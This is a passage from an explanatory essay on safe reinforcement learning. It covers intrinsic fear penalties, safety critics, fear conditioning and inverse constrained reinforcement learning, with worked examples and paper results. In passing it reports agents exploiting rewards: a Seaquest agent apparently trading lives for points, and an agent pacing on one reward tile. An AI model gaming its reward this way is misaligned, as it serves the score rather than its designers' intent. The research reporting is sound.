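The second inequality holds because no policy earns more unpenalised reward than π*. Comparing the first and last expressions gives ε̃ ≤ ε. A policy that entered danger more often than π* could not earn enough extra reward to offset the added penalty.

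Both results depend on ε being small. If the highest score came from repeatedly dying on purpose, the best policy would enter danger constantly, and the theorem would allow both frequent deaths and a large loss of reward. A large fear factor also weakens the guarantee. With λ = 40, the bound is useless once the best policy spends a fortieth of its time in danger, because it then allows a loss of 1 per step, the most any policy could lose.

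Lipton and colleagues use the example of a robot barber to show how a reward can lead an agent towards disaster. The robot gets more reward for a closer shave, and the catastrophe lies just past the closest safe shave. But even a good barber keeps the blade within a fraction of a second of a cut for most of the working day, so ε is large in this job, and a long fear radius would penalise the shaving itself.

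### When the fear model makes mistakes

No learned F is exact, and the second theorem covers the errors. It compares an agent that uses the exact fear model with one that uses a model learned from N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of return is of the order of

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′) · (V + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ′)/(1 − γ′).

Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is. The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, and more flexible models need more examples. The agent may plan with a discount factor γ′ smaller than the true γ, which shortens its horizon and keeps errors in F from spreading so far through its estimates. The second term accounts for the loss caused by this shorter horizon, and it disappears if γ′ = γ.

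The theorem is more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. Its proof limits the average error of F to 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N. For V = 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, this limit is uninformative until it drops below 1, which takes about 3.2 million examples. The theorem also measures lost return, not catastrophes, and it averages over the states that the agent visits, so a fear model could misjudge a rare, fatal situation with little effect on the average.

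F also trains on states that the current policy visits, but the improved F produces a new policy that visits other states. To cover this distribution shift, the paper's appendix adds a term proportional to

λ ∫ |ω_new(s) − ω_old(s)| ds,

where ω(s) describes how often a policy visits each state. The term is small if each policy goes to nearly the same places as the last. More examples from the old places do not reduce it.

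### Five games

In Adventure Seeker, an ordinary DQN soon learned to avoid the edges. With more training it started always moving up, presumably because higher positions give more reward, and began to fall again. The agents with intrinsic fear all stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler way to prevent forgetting, by replaying recorded catastrophes to the agent more often than other experiences. This did no better than the ordinary DQN, which suggests that the warning zone matters as well as the memory of catastrophes.

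In the second game, Cart-Pole, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart without letting the pole fall or the cart leave the screen on either side. With a fear radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the pole had already tipped too far to save. In the better runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, a graded warning that left the agent time to react. When the researchers raised the radius to 20, the agents far outperformed the ordinary DQN.

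Q-learning could in principle have passed the low value of those last five states back to earlier ones, but the agent's network would have had to retain that value, and forgetting was the original problem.

For three Atari games the researchers treated every lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The results differed:

| Game | Reward with intrinsic fear | Catastrophes with intrinsic fear |
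|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | About as many |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Much higher | Not the main result |

In Seaquest, where the player shoots fish underwater and must come up for air, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher but died no less often. Lipton and colleagues suspected that it had found a way to gain points by sacrificing lives. Unlike a blocker, a fear penalty still lets an agent enter dangerous states, and the agent will do so if the reward outweighs the penalty.

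In Freeway, the fear penalty gave the agent something to learn from long before it first scored, a benefit that has little to do with safety. The agent must guide a chicken across a busy road, and it scores only when the chicken gets all the way across. The ordinary DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes.

### How far back should the warning reach?

The Cart-Pole result raises a problem with labels made in hindsight. A fixed radius gives the same label to every state shortly before a catastrophe, whether or not the agent could still have recovered. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines *dead ends* as states from which every path leads to death. It points out that the states bordering on dead ends may be the most important to flag, because they may offer the last chance to act. A fear radius that covers only the dead ends misses these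 bordering states.

A very long radius is also a problem, because it includes states that are only weak evidence of danger. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within the next H steps. Like Lipton and colleagues, they kept safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and drew a fixed share from each. They gave unsafe examples less weight the earlier they occurred before the fall, since a stumble half a second earlier is weaker evidence of danger than one just before the robot hits the ground.

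Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the predictor was harder to train and tended to be too cautious, so it corrected the robot more often. These extra corrections lowered the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate.

A simulator allows a more direct answer. *SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) saved the 150 states before each fall of a simulated robot dog, about three seconds of movement. It then restarted the simulation from each state and let a recovery controller try to keep the robot upright. Each state was labelled by whether the controller succeeded, so a network trained on these labels learned which states that controller could recover from, however close they were to the fall.

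In simulation, with pushes of 300 to 600 newtons, the robot stayed up 90.8 per cent of the time when this network triggered the switch to the recovery controller, and 68.4 per cent when a simple rule about body rotation triggered it. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on a real robot, which did not fall when a person tried to pull it over with a rope. However, the labelling requires returning to the moment before an accident hundreds of times, which no one can do with a real crash.

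### Where the first failures happen

Intrinsic fear learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the first one, and a single example may not be enough to prevent the next. For example, an agent that has dropped the pole only to the left may have learned little about dropping it to the right and nothing about running off the screen.

Several groups responded in 2020 by changing where the failures occur. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, cited intrinsic fear among earlier approaches and trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. It has no fixed radius. If s is a failure, the critic's target C(s, a) is 1, and otherwise it is

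C(s, a) = g × the average of C(s′, a′),

where g is a discount factor below 1 and the average covers the next state and action. With g = 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure five steps later scores 0.59, and one that leads to it 20 steps later scores 0.12. The warning therefore fades with distance. Instead of lowering the reward, the critic works much like a blocker: the agent discards candidate actions whose score exceeds a threshold.

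In the first phase of training, the agent learned an easier task in a setting where failures were tolerable. In the second, it used the critic while learning a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot, for example, learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster walk, whereas an ordinary agent with the same preparation fell about three times as often. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops, but the ordinary agent did the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues proved a safety guarantee for the second phase, but their proof assumes that the first phase covered the states and actions the agent would later meet.

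They also noticed that how dangerous a move is depends on how the agent acts afterwards. A critic that learns from an agent early in training can rate a careful move as risky because reckless moves followed it. They therefore trained the critic on recent behaviour that the critic had already restricted. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer doesn't correct for this problem. A position stays in the buffer if the agent once fell from it early in training, even if the trained agent could easily recover.

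In *Recovery RL* (2020), the agent first learned from recorded failures which zones lead to violations, then began its task. A separate recovery policy took over when a violation seemed likely. In experiments on a physical robot, the ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of earlier methods.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, kept training the critic during the task but made it overestimate the chance of failure. In simulated robot tasks, this reduced failure rates by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. They also proved that, if the permitted failure rate falls on a suitable schedule, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so four times as much experience brings at most about twice as many failures. Yet even with the permitted rate set to zero, the agents failed quite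 often early in training, because the critic was still inaccurate.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) measures the difference between learning before the task and learning during it. In one of its simulated maps, an agent must keep out of a military zone and, during school hours, away from the roads around a school. A critic trained beforehand kept violations near zero. With a critic that learned during the task, the agent committed 87 and 83 per cent fewer violations than two comparison methods, but it still had to commit some. Pretraining helps only if failures are acceptable somewhere else, such as in a simulator, and if what the agent learns there carries over to the task.

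### Teaching fear by example

People learn to avoid many dangers from warnings rather than experience. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an agent a similar advantage, with a method they compared to a parent telling a child not to touch a hot stove. Their agent moved through a simulated street scene called Sidewalk. It earned a reward only for reaching a goal, and a fatal step ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent could learn nothing directly from dying.

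Before training the agent, the researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the danger within three moves, and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. A neural network with an external memory learned to tell the two apart. During the agent's training, the network compared its last few camera images with the stored examples and subtracted reward whenever the resulting fear score exceeded a chosen threshold. At a low threshold, the agent feared anything vaguely similar to the dangerous examples, and raising the threshold limited its fear to close matches.

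Episodes lasted at most 150 steps. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes each.

| Fear signal | Episode length | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| Based on a single image | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Based on a sequence, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Based on a sequence, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Based on a sequence, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

At the low and middle thresholds, the agent lasted longer than one without fear, which is some evidence that it learned to avoid death without having to die first. But it almost never reached the goal. A method that relied on a ready-made optimal policy earned a reward of 0.769 in the same environment. An agent that stood still would also last 150 steps, so longer episodes alone do not show that the agent learned to move around safely.

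The single-image version made matters worse. It gave the agent a small fear penalty at almost every step and no penalty for death, so the agent did best by ending the episode early. Intrinsic fear applies a penalty of λ for the catastrophe itself, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. If F never fell below some background level b, staying alive would incur a penalty of at least λb per step, or λb/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, that total exceeds λ once b is above 0.01, so in a task with little other reward, even a faint constant fear could make dying the better option.

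Sanchez and colleagues advise against using fear conditioning in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could make an agent take unexpected risks. Their method also needs someone who already knows the danger well enough to stage examples of approaching it.

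## How can constraints be inferred from what careful people never do?

The behavior of careful people is evidence of what is dangerous, even when nobody stages an example of the danger. A parent who always slows down when driving past a school gives up time they could easily save, which suggests they are following a constraint.

Researchers call methods that make this inference *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. Most of these methods assume that the nominal reward is known. Otherwise, many combinations of rewards and constraints could account for the same behaviour, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

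### Scoring a possible constraint

People sometimes pass up a reward for no particular reason, so the inference needs a model of how often that happens. Scobee and Sastry used the *maximum entropy* model. Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, and let R(ξ) be its total nominal reward. The model gives it the probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Better trajectories are more likely, but worse ones still occur. Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The formula is exact only if actions have no random effects.

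Now add a constraint C, which makes some trajectories impossible. The rest keep their values of exp(R) but share a smaller total, Z(C). If C permits all N demonstrations, their joint probability is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

and if C rules out even one of them, it is zero. If all candidate constraints were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the best candidate the one for which this probability is highest.

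The numerator does not depend on C, so the best constraint is the one that makes Z(C) smallest without ruling out a demonstration. Ruling out a set of trajectories reduces Z(C) by their total exp(R), which is proportional to their total probability in the original model. Scobee and Sastry therefore choose the constraint that rules out the undemonstrated trajectories with the highest total probability. If that total is m, the probability of each demonstration rises from p to p/(1 − m).

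### Three routes

Suppose three routes lead to a village. The short one has a reward of −2, the middle one −4 and the long one −6. Ten travellers all take the middle one. With no constraint, the model gives the routes probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

| Forbidden | Probability of one traveller's choice | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.117 | 0.0000000005 |
| The short route | 0.881 | 0.28 |
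| The long route | 0.119 | 0.0000000006 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the short route makes the ten choices more than 500 million times as likely, whereas forbidding only the long route makes them 17 per cent more likely.

The strength of the evidence from people avoiding a route depends on how tempting the route would otherwise be, not on how deadly it is. Suppose there is a bad-tempered bull on the short route and a minefield on the long one. The minefield is much more dangerous, but hardly anyone would have taken the long route even without it, so the travellers' behaviour gives almost no evidence of it.

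Even after the short route has been ruled out, the evidence about the long one is weak. If the long route were safe, 12 per cent of travellers would then take it, so there would be a 28 per cent chance that ten in a row would not. A program that forbids the long route would be right, because the route crosses a minefield, but the program would have forbidden a safe path through the woods on the same evidence.

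### Adding constraints one at a time

The last row of the table has the highest probability because removing an undemonstrated trajectory always raises the probability of the demonstrations. This is a problem whenever a constraint may be any set of states and actions, because the best-scoring constraint then forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. A robot under that constraint could use only the states and actions in its examples.

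Engineers can prevent this by supplying a short list of plausible constraints. They can also penalise size, which Liu and colleagues write as maximising

log m(C) − α|C|,

where |C| is the number of forbidden items and α sets the price of each. Searching every combination soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional item. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time:

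1. Start with no added constraints.
2. For every single state, action or feature (a property such as "on grass"), calculate the probability that a trajectory would include it at least once under the constraints chosen so far.
3. Drop the candidates that appear in any demonstration, and pick the most probable of the rest.
4. Check how much this addition improves the match between the model and the demonstrations. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, discard the addition and stop. Otherwise keep it and return to step 2.

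The measure of mismatch in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_demo(ξ) log(P_demo(ξ) / P_model(ξ)),

where P_demo(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow ξ. For the ten travellers, D is simply −log of the probability of the middle route. It starts at 2.14 and falls to 0.13 when the program forbids the short route. Forbidding the long route as well brings it down to 0, an improvement of 0.13.

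Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, so their algorithm would narrowly add the second prohibition. If the long route had a reward of −8, the improvement would be only 0.02, and the algorithm would not prohibit the minefield.

The divergence depends on how the demonstrations are distributed, not on how many there are. Scobee and Sastry chose it for that reason, since the joint probability of the demonstrations changes with their number. But this means the decision is the same whether ten travellers or ten thousand all take the middle route, although ten thousand are far better evidence that something is wrong with the long route.

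Choosing constraints greedily can miss the best combination, but the shortfall is limited. After two rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best possible pair, and this minimum stays above about 63 per cent for any number of rounds.

### A grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid where an agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It could move in eight directions, and shorter trips earned more reward. The hidden rules forbade certain squares, an action and a feature. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, and they agreed with the real ones.

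It also missed some of the hidden rules, including one that forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so an agent would rarely make it anyway, and its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. This is a harmless case of the minefield problem. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

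In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide. They first estimated what the walkers wanted, apart from avoiding the obstacle, by fitting a reward to people crossing the same space when it was empty. This is better than guessing the nominal reward, but it requires data from a time when the danger was absent.

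The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the ones it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold might have filled in the missing squares, at the risk of adding more false ones.

The method also requires demonstrations without lapses, because a single demonstration that passes through a state removes it from the list of candidates. If one volunteer had clipped a corner of the obstacle, the method could not have identified that square as a constraint. Scobee and Sastry suggested relaxing this requirement in later work, since many collections of recorded behaviour don't separate successes from failures.

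### Which part of a constraint is learnable at all?

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) asked which states an observer can prove to be unsafe, rather than just likely to be. They assumed that demonstrators take the permitted route with the highest reward. Their program then generates physically possible routes between the same two points that would earn more reward. Each of these must break an unknown rule somewhere, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

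The program divides the space into cells and gives each cell a value x, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The evidence becomes a set of conditions:

sum of x along each demonstration = 0
sum of x along each cheaper route ≥ 1.

To test a cell, the program sets it to 0 and looks for values for the other cells that meet all the conditions. If there are none, the cell must be unsafe.

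If a demonstrator passes up a better route through 20 undetermined cells, this shows only that at least one of them is unsafe. To prove that a particular cell is unsafe, the demonstrations have to show that the other 19 are safe. Chou and colleagues showed that this limits which states can be proved unsafe. Suppose the system moves at most a distance Δx in one step. If a state is provably unsafe, the state before it on the route is known to be safe and is at most Δx away. The unsafe state must therefore lie within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region, so demonstrations can't prove that states deeper inside are unsafe.

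Knowing this outer shell might be enough, because an agent that moves no further than Δx per step cannot reach the middle without first landing in the shell. But demonstrations seldom reveal the whole shell. If people prefer short routes, someone who walks in a straight line past a long wall gives no information about the wall, because no shorter route existed. In Chou and colleagues' experiments, the program could not prove that the areas along long straight edges were unsafe.

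In a small test, they hid a U-shaped forbidden region in a 5-by-5 grid. Before any demonstrations, there were 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden regions. The table shows how many were still possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Using only the demonstrated routes | Also using the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
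| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The routes that people declined are informative, but more demonstrations by people with the same preference for short routes could not show which of the last three possibilities is correct. These possibilities differ only in two cells, and no task on this grid has a shorter route that passes through just one of those cells.

What can be learned also depends on how the engineers describe the world. In another test, a robot had to avoid terrain with a slope above 0.05, where it would slip. Chou and colleagues had the program search for a limit on slope instead of forbidden places on the map, and it recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. Such a rule also applies to hills no one has crossed, but someone had to know beforehand that slope was what mattered.

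People do not optimise perfectly, so they may overlook a more efficient route that is safe. For recordings of people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if it scored more than 10 per cent better on the objective than the route the person took. They gave a route that scored 5 per cent better a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe. The reconstruction was less accurate than in their other experiments, which they had expected because the labels could be wrong.

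### Replacing the list with a neural network

A robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds has too many states to check one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number near 1 if action a is permitted in state s and near 0 if it is forbidden. A trajectory τ has a score ζ(τ), which is the product of the scores of its steps.

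Training alternates between two jobs. An agent first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The network's weights then move in the direction

average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the expert's trajectories − average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the agent's trajectories,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and the expert is the demonstrator. This raises the scores of what the expert did and lowers the scores of what the agent did. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. Where the agent takes a profitable shortcut that the expert never took, the score falls until the agent has to look for another way, and the cycle begins again. An extra term penalises scores below 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

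In one test, an agent was supposed to drive round a track and earned 3 points each time it moved onto a golden tile. An agent without the constraint stepped back and forth on one tile and scored more than the expert, who drove round the track as intended. The other two tests used simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both can run backwards more easily than forwards, but their experts never went further back than a hidden line. In all three tests, agents trained with the learned constraint did about as well as the expert.

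So did agents trained with a rival method adapted from imitation learning. But when Anwar and colleagues transferred the Ant's constraint to a different robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs, only their own constraint let the new agents reach expert level. Agents under the rival constraint, or under one from an ordinary classifier, never crossed the line but earned less reward than agents that ignored it. These two constraints had apparently forbidden too much, a milder case of forbidding everything undemonstrated, and counting violations alone would not have revealed the problem.

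An agent in training also visits many safe states, and the classifier can wrongly learn to reject them. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that first identifies which of the agent's states are reliably forbidden, then trains the classifier on those and the expert's states.

### Several tasks with the same constraint

A person making toast has no reason to open the china cupboard, so a program that learns only from demonstrations of toast-making may wrongly infer that the cupboard is off limits. Adding a demonstration of someone putting away the dishes corrects the mistake. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, therefore use demonstrations of different tasks. They assume that the rules, such as not breaking plates, are the same for every task, while the reward is known and differs between tasks.

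Their method is a game between a constraint and several agents, one for each task k. Each agent maximises its own reward while obeying the current constraint c. The program then chooses a new c to make

Σ [J(agent k, c) − J(expert k, c)]

as large as possible, where J is the total violation of c over an episode and the sum runs over all the tasks. It considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. An untouched cupboard in one task can no longer count as forbidden if an expert in another task opened it.

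For a single task, Kim and colleagues proved that the game produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more, by a margin that shrinks with training. The proof requires the true constraint to be among the candidates, but the program does not have to find it. The learned constraint can therefore be wrong about places that neither the agent nor the expert has reason to visit.

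On a new task, an agent may have such a reason. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which demonstrations identify the constraint completely. It requires as many different experts as there are state-action pairs, and each must give up reward because of the constraint. That would mean 648 experts for Scobee and Sastry's grid, which has 81 squares and eight moves. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems and focus instead on how the resulting agent behaves.

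Other researchers have since used the method to train control barrier functions, which let a controller correct a command that would take the system out of its safe set (*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, 2025).

### When nobody knows what the demonstrators wanted

Drivers in ordinary traffic have different destinations, and some are in more of a hurry than others, so we can't assume a single nominal reward for all of them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and requires only that the demonstrations be safe.

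They describe each way of driving by its expected totals of certain features, such as speeding or leaving the lane, with later events discounted. A constraint is a limit on some weighted sum of these totals:

φ₁f₁ + φ₂f₂ + … ≤ limit.

The weights φ and the limit are unknown. But if two drivers both stay within the limit, any mixture of their totals does too. For example, if their totals are (2, 0) and (0, 4), then (1, 2) must be safe, because it is halfway between them. The *convex safe set* contains all the mixtures of the demonstrated totals. An agent that stays inside it breaks none of the limits, however many there are and whatever the drivers wanted.

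The set is cautious enough to exclude (1, 1) in the example, even though that driver seems better behaved than the mixture (1, 2). The method does not establish that less of a feature is better, so a hidden rule might require a minimum. Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set can have the same guarantee, because for any policy outside the set, there are rewards and limits under which all the demonstrators behaved optimally and the policy is unsafe.

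A limit on an expected total is also weaker than a ban, because it can allow a rare disaster if the average stays low enough. This matters less for catastrophes when crashing is one of the features. If no demonstrator ever crashes, every mixture then has a crash total of zero, and so does every policy in the set. The guarantee does not cover crashing if it is not one of the features.

Lindner and colleagues compared the method with several methods that learn a penalty and add it to the reward. Liu and colleagues show why a penalty can fail in a new setting. Suppose a forbidden path gives a reward of 10, a permitted path gives 9, and the expert takes the permitted one. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden path explains this choice. But in a new setting where the permitted path gives only 8, the forbidden path is still worth 8.5 after the penalty, so the agent takes it, whereas a ban would still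 rule it out.

In 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain squares, the convex set always produced safe behaviour and none of the penalty methods did. At a simulated road junction, the penalty methods usually prevented crashes, which lowered the agents' reward in any case, but the agents broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. The convex set still produced safe driving when the demonstrators had only turned left or right and the new task was to go straight on. It needed about 200 demonstrations to produce good driving. With only a small number, the program sometimes found no acceptable way to drive and left the car standing at the junction.

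Kim and colleagues object that this approach treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and merely replays what the experts did, so it might do very badly on a new task. How far this is true depends on the features. If they record every state and action, the agent can only mix the demonstrations. With a few broad features, such as speed and distance from other cars, it can drive a new route as long as its feature totals match those of the demonstrations. But broad features may leave out what the demonstrators were avoiding.

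*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) learns both rewards and constraints from demonstrations. It sorts the demonstrations into groups with similar preferences and estimates separate reward weights for each group, along with one set of constraints that all groups share.

### Imagining what the expert declined

Several neural methods let an agent experiment to discover which high-reward behaviour the expert avoided, but experimenting is risky outside a simulator. Others use recordings of agents that may have broken the rules, and someone has to obtain those recordings. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that needs only safe demonstrations to learn the constraint, because it generates hypothetical violations itself.

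The program first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. It then takes 24 consecutive steps by the expert, makes 64 randomly altered versions of the actions, and predicts where each would lead. It adds each version's predicted reward to an estimate of the reward the robot could still get afterwards. If the total is higher than the expert's, the program treats the altered version as breaking a rule and trains a neural network to give it a high danger score. This inference would always be correct if the expert and the predictions were perfect. In five simulated robot tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent of the versions selected this way contained a violation.

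These imagined violations do not show where the boundary lies, so Zhang and colleagues added a test based on the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum. If an expert stops even though more reward lies just ahead, something must be holding the expert back, and the boundary is probably there.

They trained networks on each kind of evidence separately and on both together. "Ranking" in the table is the probability that the network gives a forbidden state a higher danger score than a permitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column compares the share of recorded steps the network accepted with the share that were truly permitted.

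| Evidence used | Ranking | Average error in the share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined violations | 0.778 | 0.526 |
| Conditions for an optimum | 0.564 | 0.232 |
| Both | 0.749 | 0.123 |

The network trained only on imagined violations was the best at ranking which states were worse than others, but it rejected every step in all five tasks, and an agent trained with it earned very little reward. Adding the conditions for an optimum corrected this, although those conditions were poor evidence by themselves.

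In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, as a share of the area covered by either. The overlap averaged 0.707 for their method and 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had recordings of possible violations. For every method, the researchers marked the 15 per cent of positions with the highest danger scores as forbidden, so the comparison shows how well each method located the forbidden region but not whether it would have forbidden too much.

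The robot tasks were harder. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 on which the trained robot broke the hidden rule. In the last column, a neural network's estimate of the reward replaced the true formula.

| Robot and hidden rule | ICSDICE | New method | New method with estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
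| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah, forbidden area | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

The new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent. It did best on the Ant's speed limit, where the reward increases with speed and so directly encourages violations. Even so, a Walker that breaks its rule on 74 of every 1,000 steps would be useless if each violation were a catastrophe.

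With an estimated reward, violations rose in every task, and in two of them the method did worse than ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues reversed much of this increase by training the estimate to match how the true reward changes from one state to the next. In the HalfCheetah task, this cut violations from 133.5 to 51.1. But that training used the true reward formula, which nobody has when the demonstrator is a person.

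## Does a learned constraint describe the harm or the point of no return?

Even an error-free inference method might not identify what people were trying to avoid. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway. Drivers always want to avoid a collision, but the gap they need to do so is small in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and larger in fast traffic and bad weather. The smallest acceptable gap that a program learns from their driving therefore reflects tyres and wet roads as well as the aim of avoiding collisions.

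Qadri and colleagues proved this observation under idealised conditions. They showed that constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set itself. The tube contains every state from which the demonstrators could no longer avoid the failure set. It depends on what their machine could do, so a constraint learned from one machine may not be correct for another.

### Two rules that permit the same driving

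Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres. Its driver might follow either of two rules:

never hit the wall
never be closer to the wall than v²/16.

The first rule forbids only the failure set, and the second forbids the whole tube, which includes the failure set. A driver who obeys the second rule therefore obeys the first. The reverse is also true, because a car that enters the tube will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The two rules permit the same driving, so the best permitted way to drive is the same under both, whatever the reward.

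This is the lemma behind Qadri and colleagues' result. It means that no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule the driver had in mind. With wind or other disturbances, the tube contains every state from which the worst possible disturbance would cause a crash. A lucky driver could pass through such a state unharmed, so the lemma holds only if demonstrators always allow for the worst disturbance.

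### Why the program picks the larger set

Any forbidden set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube would fit the demonstrations equally well. The theorem explains why a typical algorithm learns the tube. It analyses one round of an idealised version of the method, in which a classifier compares the states an agent visits with those an expert visits.

In the first round the agent has no constraint. It also gets a bonus for varied behaviour, so it has some chance of visiting every state, including those where it crashes. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

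ĉ(s) = log(ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ(s) measures how often each of them visits s. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite and the program forbids the state. Outside the tube, the theorem assumes that the expert visits every state at least occasionally. The score there is finite, even if the agent visits the state far more often than the expert does, and the program permits it. The forbidden set is then exactly the tube.

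The assumption about the expert is strong. In the braking example, some demonstrator must drive at 20 m/s until the car is almost exactly 25 metres from the wall, then brake as hard as the car allows. Most drivers would start braking much earlier. If they all brake at a comfortable 2.5 m/s², they start 80 metres away, and the demonstrations provide no evidence that anything closer is safe at that speed. The program would then learn the tube of a car with much weaker brakes.

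Demonstrations of many tasks help, because only the combined routes have to cover the safe states. Qadri and colleagues show that the proof still holds if the expert's visits are added up over all tasks, provided the tasks have the same dynamics and constraint.

Learning the tube is an advantage for a program that will control the same machine, since the tube indicates when a safety filter should step in. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* labels simulated states with a learned constraint, trains a filter on those labels, and compares it with a filter trained on the true labels. Both filters had collision rates below 2 per cent on three of four simulated systems. The fourth system, a small quadrotor aircraft, crashed in 17.1 per cent of runs with the filter trained on learned labels and in 1.5 per cent with the filter trained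 on true labels. A slower training procedure reduced the crash rate with learned labels to 9.3 per cent.

Another system was a robot that could stop instantly, so its tube was no larger than the obstacle. The learned constraint correctly covered the obstacle, but also covered open ground further away, where the demonstrators had rarely gone.

### Giving each car the other's constraint

A second car brakes at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If inference has worked perfectly for both cars and an engineer then swaps their constraints, the result depends on how each car uses the constraint it receives. An agent that plans ahead uses its knowledge of its own brakes to stay out of the forbidden set. A last-moment blocker does nothing until the next step would enter that set, and then brakes as hard as it can. Both cars approach at 20 m/s and have to stop at the wall.

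| Car's own braking | Constraint learned from a car that brakes at | Agent that plans ahead | Last-moment blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Safe, but slower than necessary | Safe, but brakes too early |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | Safe, with no time lost | Hits the wall at 14 m/s |

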